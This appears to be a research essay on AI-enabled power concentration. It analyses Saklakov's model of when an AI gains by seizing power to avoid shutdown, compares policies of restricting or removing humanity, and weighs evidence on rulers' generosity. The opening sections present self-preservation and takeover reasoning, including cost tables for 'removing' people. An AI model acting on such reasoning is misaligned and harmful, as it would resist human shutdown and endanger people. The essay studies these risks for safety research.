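Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI that doesn't care about people would gain by seizing power from them. The AI receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it is running. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. If it attacks, it pays a cost *C* and loses that step's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, cooperating is worth

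1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)),

and attacking is worth

δ/(1 − δ) − *C*.

The AI therefore gains by attacking if *C* is less than

δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)).

The table gives the largest loss, measured in steps of reward, that an actor can take from attacking and still benefit overall. The second and third rows apply Saklakov's formula to smaller risks than those in the paper.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown at each step | Highest cost at which attacking pays |
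|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | None |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |

A patient AI will give up a lot to remove even a 1 per cent risk of being shut down at each step, because it would lose its whole future, while an impatient one doesn't attack even if that risk is 50 per cent. If the AI loses only one step by attacking, it attacks when its discount factor δ is above 1/(1 + √*p*), where *p* is the risk of shutdown at each step. For a risk of 1 per cent, this threshold is about 0.91.

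Saklakov then adds a human authority that can either trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would gain by attacking, the authority expects an attack and acts first, so there is no stable peace. If the AI would lose by attacking and the authority knows this, both sides can leave each other alone. The authority will still try to shut down a harmless AI if it wrongly believes the AI is dangerous.

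For a human controller, the closest equivalent to being shut down is losing power, so *p* becomes the chance each year that other people overthrow the controller. A secure controller has a very low *p*, and the third row of the table shows that a low enough *p* removes the reason to attack. Preparing an attack could also raise *p*, since people who discover the plan have more reason to try to overthrow the controller.

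The model probably overstates the appeal of attacking, because it assumes that every attack succeeds. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, then with a discount factor of 0.99, a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and a cost of 10, the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above about 61 per cent. The model also assumes that people contribute nothing, since the AI's reward is the same with or without them.

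Saklakov gives the AI only two choices, and one of them, "confrontation", covers everything from disabling an off-switch to killing everyone. We therefore can't infer from the result whether a controller that wanted more security would try to get rid of people or only lock them out of its data centres.

### Leaving people free, restricting them or removing them

Suppose a controller can leave other people free, restrict them by watching them and denying them advanced computers and weapons, or remove them by killing them or driving them somewhere they can do no harm. If a threat from other people succeeded, the controller would lose 1,000 units of value. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works and don't indicate how likely each outcome is.

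| Policy | Benefit from other people | Cost of the policy | Chance of a successful threat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave free | 2 | 0 | 1% | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Restrict | 1 | 2 | 0.1% | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 |
| Remove | 0 | 20 | 2% | −20 − 20 = −40 |

Here the controller does best by restricting people. Removing them is the most dangerous policy because people who expect to die have no reason to hold back. Some would escape the first attack, and some of the controller's own helpers might change sides. Other people's value to the controller hardly affects the result. Even if they had no value to it, restriction would be worth −3 and removal would still be worth −40. So even a controller that gained nothing from other people and faced only risk from them would do better to keep them alive.

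Either of the other policies can be best if the numbers are different. In one case, people are less dangerous, with a risk of 0.05 per cent if they are free and 0.01 per cent if they are restricted. In a second case, these lower risks still apply, but the controller would lose 1,000,000 if a threat succeeded, and removal carries a risk of only 0.001 per cent.

| Policy | Original numbers | People are less dangerous | Enormous stake and safe removal |
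|---|---|---|---|
| Leave free | −8 | 1.5 | −498 |
| Restrict | −2 | −1.1 | −101 |
| Remove | −40 | −40 | −30 |

If people are less dangerous, the controller should leave them free, because the losses from restrictions outweigh the harm they prevent. It removes people only in the last case, and only if it thinks losing its position would be 50,000 times as bad as the losses from removing them. A controller who hoped to shape the whole future might think so, but one who wanted only a comfortable life is unlikely to.

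The controller must also believe that attacking the rest of humanity is ten times less likely to go wrong than a working system of restrictions, and it must trust an estimate of one in 100,000 for something nobody has ever tried. If the true risk of removal were above about 0.008 per cent, restriction would be better. It would also be better if the controller could make it safer without giving up much. If giving up another 10 cut the risk of restriction to 0.001 per cent, restricting people would be worth 1 − 12 − 10 = −21, compared with −30 for removing them.

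Time could change the comparison, because a controller would have to maintain restrictions every year but would remove people only once. In the original example, suppose that restriction is worth −2 every year, while removal is worth −40 now and ends the danger for good. With a discount factor of 0.9, restricting people forever is worth −20, which is still better than removal. With a discount factor above 0.95, removal is better. Patience, which gave Olson's ruler a reason to protect its taxpayers, here gives the controller a reason to remove people whose contribution is worth less to it than the effort of guarding against them. If people are less dangerous and leaving them free is worth 1.5 every year, a patient controller has even more reason to do so.

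Removing everyone else might not end the danger. If five executives shared control, each would still have to worry about the other four and about their AI. Each would also know that the others had been willing to remove people they considered a risk.

### Can people be both powerless and dangerous?

The conclusion that other people become only a source of risk runs into trouble whether or not the controller's advantage is decisive. If it is decisive, other people can do the controller little harm, so it has little to gain by acting against them. If they can do it a lot of harm, its advantage isn't decisive, and fear of retaliation should still restrain it.

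Fearon thinks that states with nuclear weapons will keep the power to retaliate. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state without AGI would still be dangerous to invade if it could destroy some of the attacker's cities, however good the attacker's drones were. If AGI threatened its missiles, that state could smuggle bombs into cities in advance or find other ways to deliver them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider how AI might instead remove the power to retaliate, by revealing where submarines and mobile launchers are or by making missile defence work. The AI's owner would then have what they call a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish this from a lesser dominance in which a state could subdue its opponents in other ways but nuclear deterrence would survive.

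Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason not to rely too heavily on Fearon's list of countermeasures, and also a reason for a cautious controller to doubt its own plan, unless it trusted its AI's assurance that no hidden bomb would go off.

People can be dangerous without being able to deter anyone. A government with missiles can promise not to fire them if the controller leaves it alone, which gives the controller a reason for restraint. But the danger might come from a few unknown people among billions, such as someone with a homemade virus. Nobody can promise on behalf of these people, so the controller gains little safety by treating everyone else well. Even if the controller feared them, the threat they pose would give the public no bargaining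 power. Mohseni's model leaves this case out because it treats humanity as a single bargainer.

How dangerous people are also depends on what they expect to lose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts from the premise that if only the United States had superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. A controller could reduce the threat by convincing others that they would keep their governments and property, but they would need a reason to believe it, which is the commitment problem.

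The dilemma may also hold only for the present, because a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of a successful threat stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. The yearly risk could also rise as computers become cheaper and more people learn how to build AGI. A controller that is safe today might therefore still want to act before its advantage disappears.

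This is the reasoning behind preventive war, and it applies to a side that expects to become weaker. A controller whose lead is growing can expect to deal with any threat more easily later. It can also start with light restrictions and tighten them if they prove too weak, but it can't bring people back if removing them proves unnecessary. The argument from time is strongest for a controller that has a decisive advantage now, expects to lose it, and can't preserve it by restricting others.

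### The American nuclear monopoly

Some people thought the United States was in this position after the Second World War. It was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. A speaker told Carnegie Council (2010) that this test was the ninth nuclear explosion and the first that Americans had not carried out.

Some people supported attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes. But much of Russell's writing at the time recommended threatening war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, which is closer to restriction than to removal. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States and influenced military planning. Leaders were often cryptic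 about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

The American government also tried restriction by agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list several proposals for controlling the atomic bomb internationally, beginning with those of the physicist Niels Bohr in 1944. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have given an international authority control of dangerous atomic work everywhere. The United States would have given up its own bombs once the system was working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and they never agreed.

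No attack followed, partly because the monopoly gave the United States much less power than it seemed to. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes the United States as the undisputed world power, while much of Europe lay in ruins and the Soviet Union faced a huge task of reconstruction. But the United States was rapidly disbanding its army. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, saw in 1946 that the country lacked the military means to counter the Soviet Union, even though many Americans thought the bomb would be enough. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Even after using them all, it would have had to stop the surviving Soviets from building their own bomb, and perhaps from occupying Western Europe.

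Leaders may also have thought they had more time. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes predictions of when other countries would get the bomb as a crucial influence on policy. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years. But Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, expected it to need about twenty. Someone who believed them had little reason to start a war in 1947. Moral restraint probably mattered too, though no one can say how much.

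Of the three policies, the United States considered removing the threat by force, tried to restrict it by treaty, and ended up leaving the Soviet Union free to build a bomb. The risk grew, as advocates of preventive war had predicted, but the Soviet attack that many had feared never came. Deterrence lasted four decades, with some very dangerous moments. Avoiding a preventive war in the 1940s therefore looks like the right choice, though it would look different if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended worse.

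The case counts against the idea that an actor with a temporary monopoly on a terrible weapon will always use it against a future rival. The United States also held back in the early 1960s, when it considered crippling China's nuclear programme. When Israel acted preventively against Iraq in 1981, it bombed a reactor and left the population alone, as we would expect if the danger came from a particular technology.

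The case is weaker evidence about a controller of transformative AI, because the American monopoly didn't satisfy premise 1 or premise 3. The United States couldn't be sure of winning, and it needed allies, soldiers, workers and voters, many of whom would have objected to a surprise attack. Its bombs could destroy a laboratory only if somebody knew where the laboratory was. AI might find the laboratory and disable it without killing anyone, which would make restriction much easier than it was in 1946. But AI could also make a larger attack easier, and it would not need a bomber crew's consent.

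Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the fear of falling behind in AI would lead to preventive war between two rival states today. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and strikes might not eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take such a risk again by attacking a rival whose AI was clearly improving itself at great speed and was about to leave the attacker powerless.

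## Whether the controller's own motives would make up for lost incentives

According to premise 5, sympathy, conscience and similar motives would not replace the selfish reasons a controller had lost. This premise is easy to doubt when the controller is human, since people often look after dying relatives and old pets without expecting anything in return. Moral restraint may also have been one reason the United States never used its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union.

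### Motives that don't depend on need

Hume relied on compassion to protect creatures too weak to resist. People feel it most for those they can see, so a controller might feed a hungry family at the gate and forget a distant province. Moral principle can also protect people the controller feels little compassion for. Someone who believes that people have a right to their homes will let them stay even if he dislikes them.

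A controller who wanted esteem or company would still want something from other people. Praise means little from people who are afraid to criticise, so a controller who wanted honest admiration would have to leave some people free to withhold it. But a few hundred friends and critics might be enough to satisfy that wish. Some rulers are content with flattery, and others might prefer AI companions.

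Loyalty to a nation or a religion could lead a controller to share its wealth with millions of people it had never met. That loyalty would do nothing for people outside the group, and the controller may be hostile to the group's old enemies.

### Cheap generosity

Suppose AI raises the world's output a thousandfold, from 100 units to 100,000, and one controller owns all of it. If the controller gives away 1 per cent, other people receive 1,000 units, ten times the world's previous output. The controller needs only a very slight concern for others to do this, so a small α in Mohseni's model could be enough. Christiano relies on the same idea in his reply to Soares about an AI with a faint wish for people to survive.

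Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much people share with strangers who have no power over them. In 2023, the main donor countries gave about 0.37 per cent of their national income. At that rate, the controller would give away 3.7 times the world's former output. But donors gave about half a per cent in the early 1960s, when they were much poorer, so growing richer has not led them to give a larger share. Some aid also buys influence, which a controller wouldn't need.

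A controller's gifts might not grow with its wealth at all. That depends on what it wants the rest for. Consider a comfort-seeker, who gets the same extra satisfaction from each doubling of wealth, and a builder, who wants as many machines as possible and values the millionth as much as the first. Let Y be total output and x the amount given away. The comfort-seeker maximises

99 × ln(Y − x) + ln(x),

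where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount whenever the number inside it doubles. The best gift is Y/100, or 1 per cent of whatever there is. The builder maximises

(Y − x) + 50 × ln(x),

and its best gift is 50 units, however large Y becomes.

| | Gift when output is 100 | Gift when output is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort-seeker | 1 | 1,000 |
| Builder | 50 | 50 |

When the world was poor, the builder gave away half of everything and would have seemed much kinder than the other controller. After the growth, it gives away 0.05 per cent, which leaves other people with the same amount as before, half of what the world used to produce. So the argument that generosity becomes cheap as wealth grows works for controllers who eventually have enough, but not for those whose aims can use any amount of wealth.

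The controller's generosity would make up for lost incentives only where goods become plentiful. AI might make food and medicine a thousand times cheaper, but it can't increase the supply of land nearly as much, and a controller that wanted all the farmland would have to give some up to leave people where they lived. Even people who received ten times the former output would depend on the controller to keep giving, and some would consider that dependence a harm in itself.

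### Ideology, revenge and successors

Some rulers object to how people live, and a ruler who thinks a religion is evil won't tolerate it just because doing so takes few resources. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth of the population or more, even though they needed those people to grow rice. If ideology can override a need for workers, it can probably override a mild wish to be generous.

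Great wealth also makes cruelty easier to afford. A controller with an old grudge could spend 1 per cent of its output on revenge as easily as on gifts.

Sharing control among several people makes it more likely that at least one of them is generous, but also that at least one is vindictive. Suppose five executives each own a fifth of the output, and each has a 50 per cent chance of giving away 1 per cent of that share. The chance that at least one of them gives is then 97 per cent, and a single gift would be twice the world's former output. But the others might not bother to stop a vindictive owner.

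A kind controller may also have an unkind successor. If each new ruler has a 90 per cent chance of being decent, the chance that ten in a row are decent is only about 35 per cent. Four Roman emperors in succession, from Nerva to Antoninus Pius, left power to adopted heirs whom historians mostly admire. The fifth, Marcus Aurelius, left it to his son Commodus, who ruled so badly that members of his own household had him killed. A controller could instruct its AI to carry out its wishes after its death. This would keep a ruler like Commodus from taking over, but it would also stop a better successor from correcting the controller's mistakes.

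### Giving when nobody can refuse

Economists have tried to separate generosity from fear of rejection by comparing two games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the second person rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second person has to take whatever the first offers.

Cooper and Kagel's (2013) survey of the experiments, *Other-Regarding Preferences*, reports that people in rich countries usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money in the ultimatum game. These offers may not show generosity, because recipients reject low offers so often that a purely selfish person would also do best by offering about that much.

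To find out which motive was at work, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, 1994) had people play either the ultimatum game or the dictator game for real money, with an anonymous partner in another room. Offers were much lower in the dictator game, averaging about 20 per cent, so fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers. Doubling the sum from $5 to $10 made no significant difference. In the $10 dictator game, 79 per cent still gave something and 20 per cent gave half, according to Bolton, Katok and Zwick (*Dictator game giving*, 1998).

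*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money, though more than a third gave nothing. Premise 5 is therefore false as a claim about people in general, since many will share a small windfall with a stranger who can neither reward nor punish them.

Some of these dictators may have worried about what the experimenter would think. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, dictators privately divided $10 by filling an envelope with dollar bills and slips of paper, so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Two-thirds gave nothing, and fewer than 6 per cent gave half. But Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of the experimenter's presence directly and found none. They attribute the low gifts in Hoffman's experiment to differences in the written instructions.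 Either way, a third of Hoffman's dictators gave money that nobody could trace to them, which suggests they acted from compassion or principle rather than a wish for esteem.

In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, Bolton and Zwick gave the first player a choice between an equal split and one that favoured the first player. The recipient could refuse the unequal split, but only the recipient lost money by refusing. In the last five of ten rounds, every first player chose the unequal split, even when it was only slightly unequal. Bolton, Katok and Zwick later found that dictators seem to decide how much to give over a whole session, not in each game, and that those who gave to several people showed little tendency to treat them equally. A controller might likewise set aside 1 per cent for other people and spend all of it on a few favourites.

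### When the giver can also take

In a standard dictator game, the dictator can only give, whereas a controller could also take what people already have. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested how much this matters with students at the University of Maryland. Every player received $5 and each dictator received another $5. In the basic version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5. They could also take up to $1 from the other player in a second version, and up to $5 in a third. The fourth version kept the $5 limit, but all the players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

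| Version | Dictators | Share who gave | Average change in the recipient's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 24 | 71% | +$1.33 |
| Could take $1 | 46 | 35% | +$0.33 |
| Could take $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could take $5 of earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When people could also take a single dollar, the share who gave anything halved. List suggests that in the usual game people feel they are expected to give, and that giving nothing looks less selfish when they could have taken something. Engel's analysis found no significant effect from such an option. Zhang and Ortmann repeated his analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and traced this result to how Engel had coded these experiments. In their version, the option clearly reduced giving.

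When the players in a dictator game had worked for their money, 66 per cent of the dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. Respect for what people have earned may therefore protect them better than generosity does. A controller might likewise respect a farmer's claim to land, but be less willing to respect a claim to income that came entirely from the controller's own machines.

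These averages are less reassuring when everyone has the same dictator. In the version where dictators could take $5 of unearned money, recipients kept about half of their $5 on average, but half of the dictators took $4.50 or more. If fifty recipients each have a different dictator, some will do well and others badly, but with a single controller, everyone's outcome depends on how that one actor behaves.

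### How little the laboratory shows

Most participants in these games were students dividing a few dollars. Levitt and List (2007) argue in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* that choices also depend on who is watching, the context, and how researchers select the people and tasks. They expect money to outweigh morality more often as the stakes rise, according to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, so small-stakes games may make people look more generous than they would be with more at stake.

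The best evidence on large stakes comes from ultimatum games. In an experiment by Andersen and colleagues, which Cooper and Kagel describe, the highest stakes were a thousand times the lowest. As the stakes rose, people offered a smaller share but a larger amount. At the highest stakes, more than three-quarters of them offered less than 20 per cent. Recipients rejected only one offer in 24, which shows how hard it is to refuse even an unfair share of a very large sum. The instructions had encouraged low offers, so the exact shares mean little. Still, the pattern fits the argument that someone with vast resources can give others a lot by giving up a small share.

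*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) examined whether people's behaviour in these games predicts how they behave elsewhere. Participants played dictator, ultimatum and other games with £10 at a time. On another day, as they left the laboratory, they met one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. They also reported how often they had done things like giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. How they played the games did not significantly explain either their behaviour in the staged situations or their past conduct. Since dictator games did not predict whether students would help someone that same week, they are weak evidence of how a person would rule the world for decades.

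### Whether power changes people

A decent person might also become less decent after gaining control. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and could increase their own pay by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to do this. In the second, which had 240 participants and lasted longer, people who scored well on honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

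Part of this effect may come from opportunity rather than a change of character, because leaders with more options had more ways to profit, and a controller would have even more. But power doesn't affect everyone in the same way. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that it made people more selfish if being moral was a small part of how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it was a large part.

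Some well-known findings about power have not held up. In a 2006 experiment with 57 people, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked participants to write about either having power over someone or someone having power over them, and then to draw an E on their foreheads. The first group was almost three times as likely as the second to draw an E that looked backwards to other people, as if they had stopped considering how others saw it. A project called Many Labs 3 repeated this with about 3,000 people and found almost no difference. A 2010 study of 42 people reported that standing in a powerful pose raised testosterone and made people take more risks, but a later study of 200 found neither effect.

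Those failures are evidence against the idea that a brief feeling of power makes people inconsiderate. They are less relevant to Bendahan's experiments, in which leaders actually controlled other people's money. None of this research followed anyone who held power for years, surrounded by people afraid to disagree.

### Who would gain sole control

Researchers assigned most of these roles at random, but nobody will choose a controller that way. Suppose 5 per cent of people are ruthless, and that they are ten times as likely as others to become head of a leading AI project. About 34 per cent of the people in that position would then be ruthless. If they are also ten times as likely as the other heads to try to seize sole control, and equally likely to succeed when they try, they would make up about 84 per cent of controllers. Herd's worry that the worst person would move first concerns this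 difference in who tries to seize control.

These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. A 2019 review by Karen Landay and colleagues found only a weak tendency for people with psychopathic traits to become leaders in ordinary organisations. Those leaders had not tried to seize power, so the review covers only the first step, becoming a leader. Someone could also gain control without seeking it, for example if their project made an unexpected breakthrough, or seize it for fear that somebody worse would. An international project with an appointed head might attract people who were more cautious or better at committee work.

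Would-be rulers have needed human allies, so a reputation for betraying friends has hurt their chances, though some tyrants have taken power anyway. Such a reputation would matter less for someone who could seize control with machines.

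## Whether power concentration is a risk distinct from others

Work on AI takeover and terrorism should also address power concentration if it is only a form of one of those dangers. But if it is a separate risk, people could deal with both and still end up under a ruler they can't remove. Someone who used obedient machines to seize sole control, for instance, would already have solved the alignment problem.

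*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models will help users shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, in which someone acquires power, other people lose theirs, and the arrangement becomes entrenched. A coup that collapses after a month would not meet this definition because the arrangement never becomes entrenched.

For practical purposes, two risks are distinct if we could get rid of one and still face the other. Four questions help to decide whether this is true of power concentration:

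- Can it happen while AI does what its operators want?
- Does it have causes of its own?
- Does it leave the world in a different state?
- Does preventing it take different measures?

The table gives answers for typical cases.

| Risk | Possible with obedient AI? | Typical cause | Who has power afterwards | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Yes | An operator uses a large lead against everyone else | A few people | Checks on the people who direct AI |
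| AI takeover | No | AI pursues goals that nobody intended | AI systems | Alignment, and the ability to shut AI down |
| Misuse by outsiders | Yes | Dangerous abilities reach people who want to do harm | Usually the same people as before | Restricted access |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Competition pushes people to hand decisions to AI | Perhaps nobody | Agreed limits on what people hand over |
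| Economic inequality | Yes | Income moves from workers to owners | Often still a government that can tax the rich | Taxes and payments |
| Ordinary autocracy | Yes, or with no AI at all | A ruler wins over soldiers and officials | The ruler and those helpers | Elections, courts and a loyal army |

### When the AI does as its owner says

The case for treating power concentration as a separate risk is strongest when we compare it with AI takeover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A robot army that obeyed its owner's every order would not fit this description, even if no one else had any control over it.

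Better alignment could increase the danger from the owner. Suppose a project has built AI powerful enough to take over the world. If the AI disobeys, it takes over, but if it obeys, there is a 20 per cent chance that the person in charge uses it to take over.

| Chance that the AI obeys | AI takes over | Its operator takes over | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 72% |
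| 100% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In this invented example, alignment research makes the world much safer, but it also doubles the risk from the operator, who is more likely to have an obedient AI to misuse. Operators might also become bolder once they could trust their systems. If the chance that the AI is obedient rose from 50 to 90 per cent, and the chance that an operator with an obedient AI seizes power rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the total chance of a takeover, by AI or by its operator, would rise slightly, from 60 to 64 per cent.

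The distinction appeared early in the literature, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). The paper divides the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs. It discusses concentration of power under malicious use, as "top-down" misuse in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. In this account, power concentration is therefore separate from AI takeover but still a kind of misuse.

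Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm, and list five such risks from AI:

- a takeover by misaligned AGI;
- the use of aligned AGI to dominate the world for malevolent ends;
- a war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society;
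- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what somebody wants.

They argue that these risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one risk gives us little reason to reject the others. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can worry less about a misaligned AGI, but has no reason to worry less about an aligned one controlled by the wrong people.

The five are not completely independent, though. Someone who doubts that AGI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage can dismiss world domination, and has less reason to expect a war to prevent it. That war could still happen if governments wrongly believed that a rival was about to gain this advantage, and it would kill people even though no one had ever held concentrated power.

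Official lists of AI risks don't settle whether power concentration is a distinct risk. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Concentration of power isn't one of the eight headings under these groups, though the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions it in his foreword. But they limited this edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so its absence from the headings isn't evidence that they consider the problem minor or part of another one.

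### One set of defences for two dangers

Tom Davidson, who has done much to draw attention to AI-enabled coups, has said that their threat model is similar to that of AI takeover. In both, AI becomes good at things like strategy and hacking, institutions come to rely on it, and it then helps to overpower them. A parliament surrounded by armed robots is in the same position whether the robots are following a general's orders or their own plan.

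Many safeguards would help against both a misaligned AI and a person who uses AI to seize power. A test that can uncover an AI's hidden goals may also uncover a hidden loyalty to a chief executive. Good computer security makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a system's training and harder for the system to escape. If a company has to tell outsiders what its AI can do, they have more time to prepare for either danger.

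A human attempt to seize power can also lead to an AI takeover. Someone planning a coup has to rely on AI for work that most people would refuse to do, and can't ask many people to check that work. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter may give it the power it needs to pursue them.

The same safeguard can work against one danger and fail against another, depending on who controls it. An executive who orders the tests and reads the results can find an AI's unwanted goals and leave in place a loyalty he put there. Keeping a powerful system in a secure building with a staff of ten makes theft less likely but also gives those ten people exclusive access.

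Obedience is the most difficult case. To prevent an AI takeover, we want people to be able to correct the system or switch it off even when it disagrees, but to prevent a coup, we want it to refuse some orders from the people who run it. A system that refuses illegal orders may also wrongly refuse a lawful order to shut down. A designer could try to make a system that always accepts being switched off but refuses to seize power for anyone. That would rule out the most dangerous orders, but someone plotting a coup could still switch off systems protecting a legitimate government.

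A government that fears a coup could make one easier by putting its own loyalists in charge of the AI companies. These appointments would not reduce the risk of misaligned AI, and might increase it if the loyalists knew less about the technology than the people they replaced.

There is some evidence that experts see the risks as separate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds. The experts could see one another's reasons and change their answers. They estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from each risk between 2025 and 2030, first if organisations and governments carried on as usual and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

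| Risk | As usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The experts expected precautions to help slightly less with centralised power than with misalignment. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, an advantage that technical measures alone can't easily reverse. But the difference is small given that the 18 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 25. The category also included the unfair distribution of benefits, and $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The survey therefore supports the view that the problem needs political remedies, but it is weak evidence about how likely one actor is to gain sole control.

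Another reason for doubt is that power concentration may be only a stage on the way to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term future and every realistic means of regaining it. A temporary dictatorship wouldn't meet this standard. Even permanent rule by one person is hard to classify, because a human would still be deciding humanity's future. The paper leaves open how much it matters whether one person or billions hold that influence. If it matters a great deal, permanent sole rule is a catastrophe in its own right, even if the ruler never kills anyone.

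### Misuse, gradual disempowerment and inequality

Misuse by outsiders differs from power concentration mainly in its remedy. A government can reduce the danger from a terrorist with a virus by watching people closely and restricting the best AI to a few trusted groups. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this response could go too far and help entrench a totalitarian regime.

Gradual disempowerment is more closely connected to power concentration. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them, as companies and governments that handed more decisions to AI outcompeted those that didn't. A chief executive who made every decision herself would lose business to faster rivals, so even the owners of AI might be unable to change course. A controller without rivals could make decisions slowly without being outcompeted. Sole control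 could therefore prevent gradual disempowerment, but strong competition could stop any actor from gaining that control.

The two risks still share a cause, which is that institutions stop needing people. One could also make the other easier, since a small group trying to take over would meet less resistance once workers and voters had lost their influence.

Economic inequality is easier to separate from power concentration. In one country, 1 per cent of the people might own nearly all the AI, but voters could still tax them, break up their companies and send them to prison. In another, a ruler might pay everyone the same generous income but could stop anyone's payments at any time. The second country has more equal incomes but more concentrated power.

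Inequality can lead to concentration of power if the rich buy influence over the officials who are supposed to tax them. Bengio and colleagues report that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital, who would then have more money to spend on such influence. Redistribution would help only while a government could still enforce it.

Of the other risks, ordinary autocracy is the hardest to separate from power concentration through AI. Some of the same safeguards, such as independent courts and an army loyal to the constitution, would help to stop a dictator who uses AI to watch his opponents. The main difference is how long his rule might last. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that autocratic regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the dictator's death. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for almost forty years, but the country held free elections within two years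 of his death in 1975. An AI system that went on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions could prevent such a transition.

If AI made autocracies more common but not much harder to end, it might not create a new kind of risk. Power concentration through AI therefore differs from ordinary autocracy only as it approaches the condition in premise 1, where one actor gains control and keeps it.

### Living under a kind ruler

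The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why a single actor in control of transformative AI could be bad for everyone else even if it used its power well. In his account, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to answer for it. A slave with a gentle master may do as he pleases every day, but only because the master allows it, so the slave has reason to watch the master's moods and avoid annoying him.

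Pettit accepts some interference. A tax inspector interferes with people but doesn't dominate them if they can appeal to a court and vote to change the law. A single actor in control of transformative AI would by definition dominate everyone, since no court or voter could overrule it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, if the gentle master will almost certainly never interfere, his slave is nearly as free as anyone else. Pettit objects that on such a view, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their masters, which seems to mistake a way of coping with unfreedom for freedom.

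The disagreement matters less over a long period. Even if only the probability of interference counts, people under a kind controller also have to consider its successors, who are unlikely to all be decent. But domination isn't as bad as extinction. People under a kind controller could still raise families, write books and enjoy much better medicine than we have. Pettit's theory gives a reason to count their position as a harm, but calling it a catastrophe requires a further judgement.

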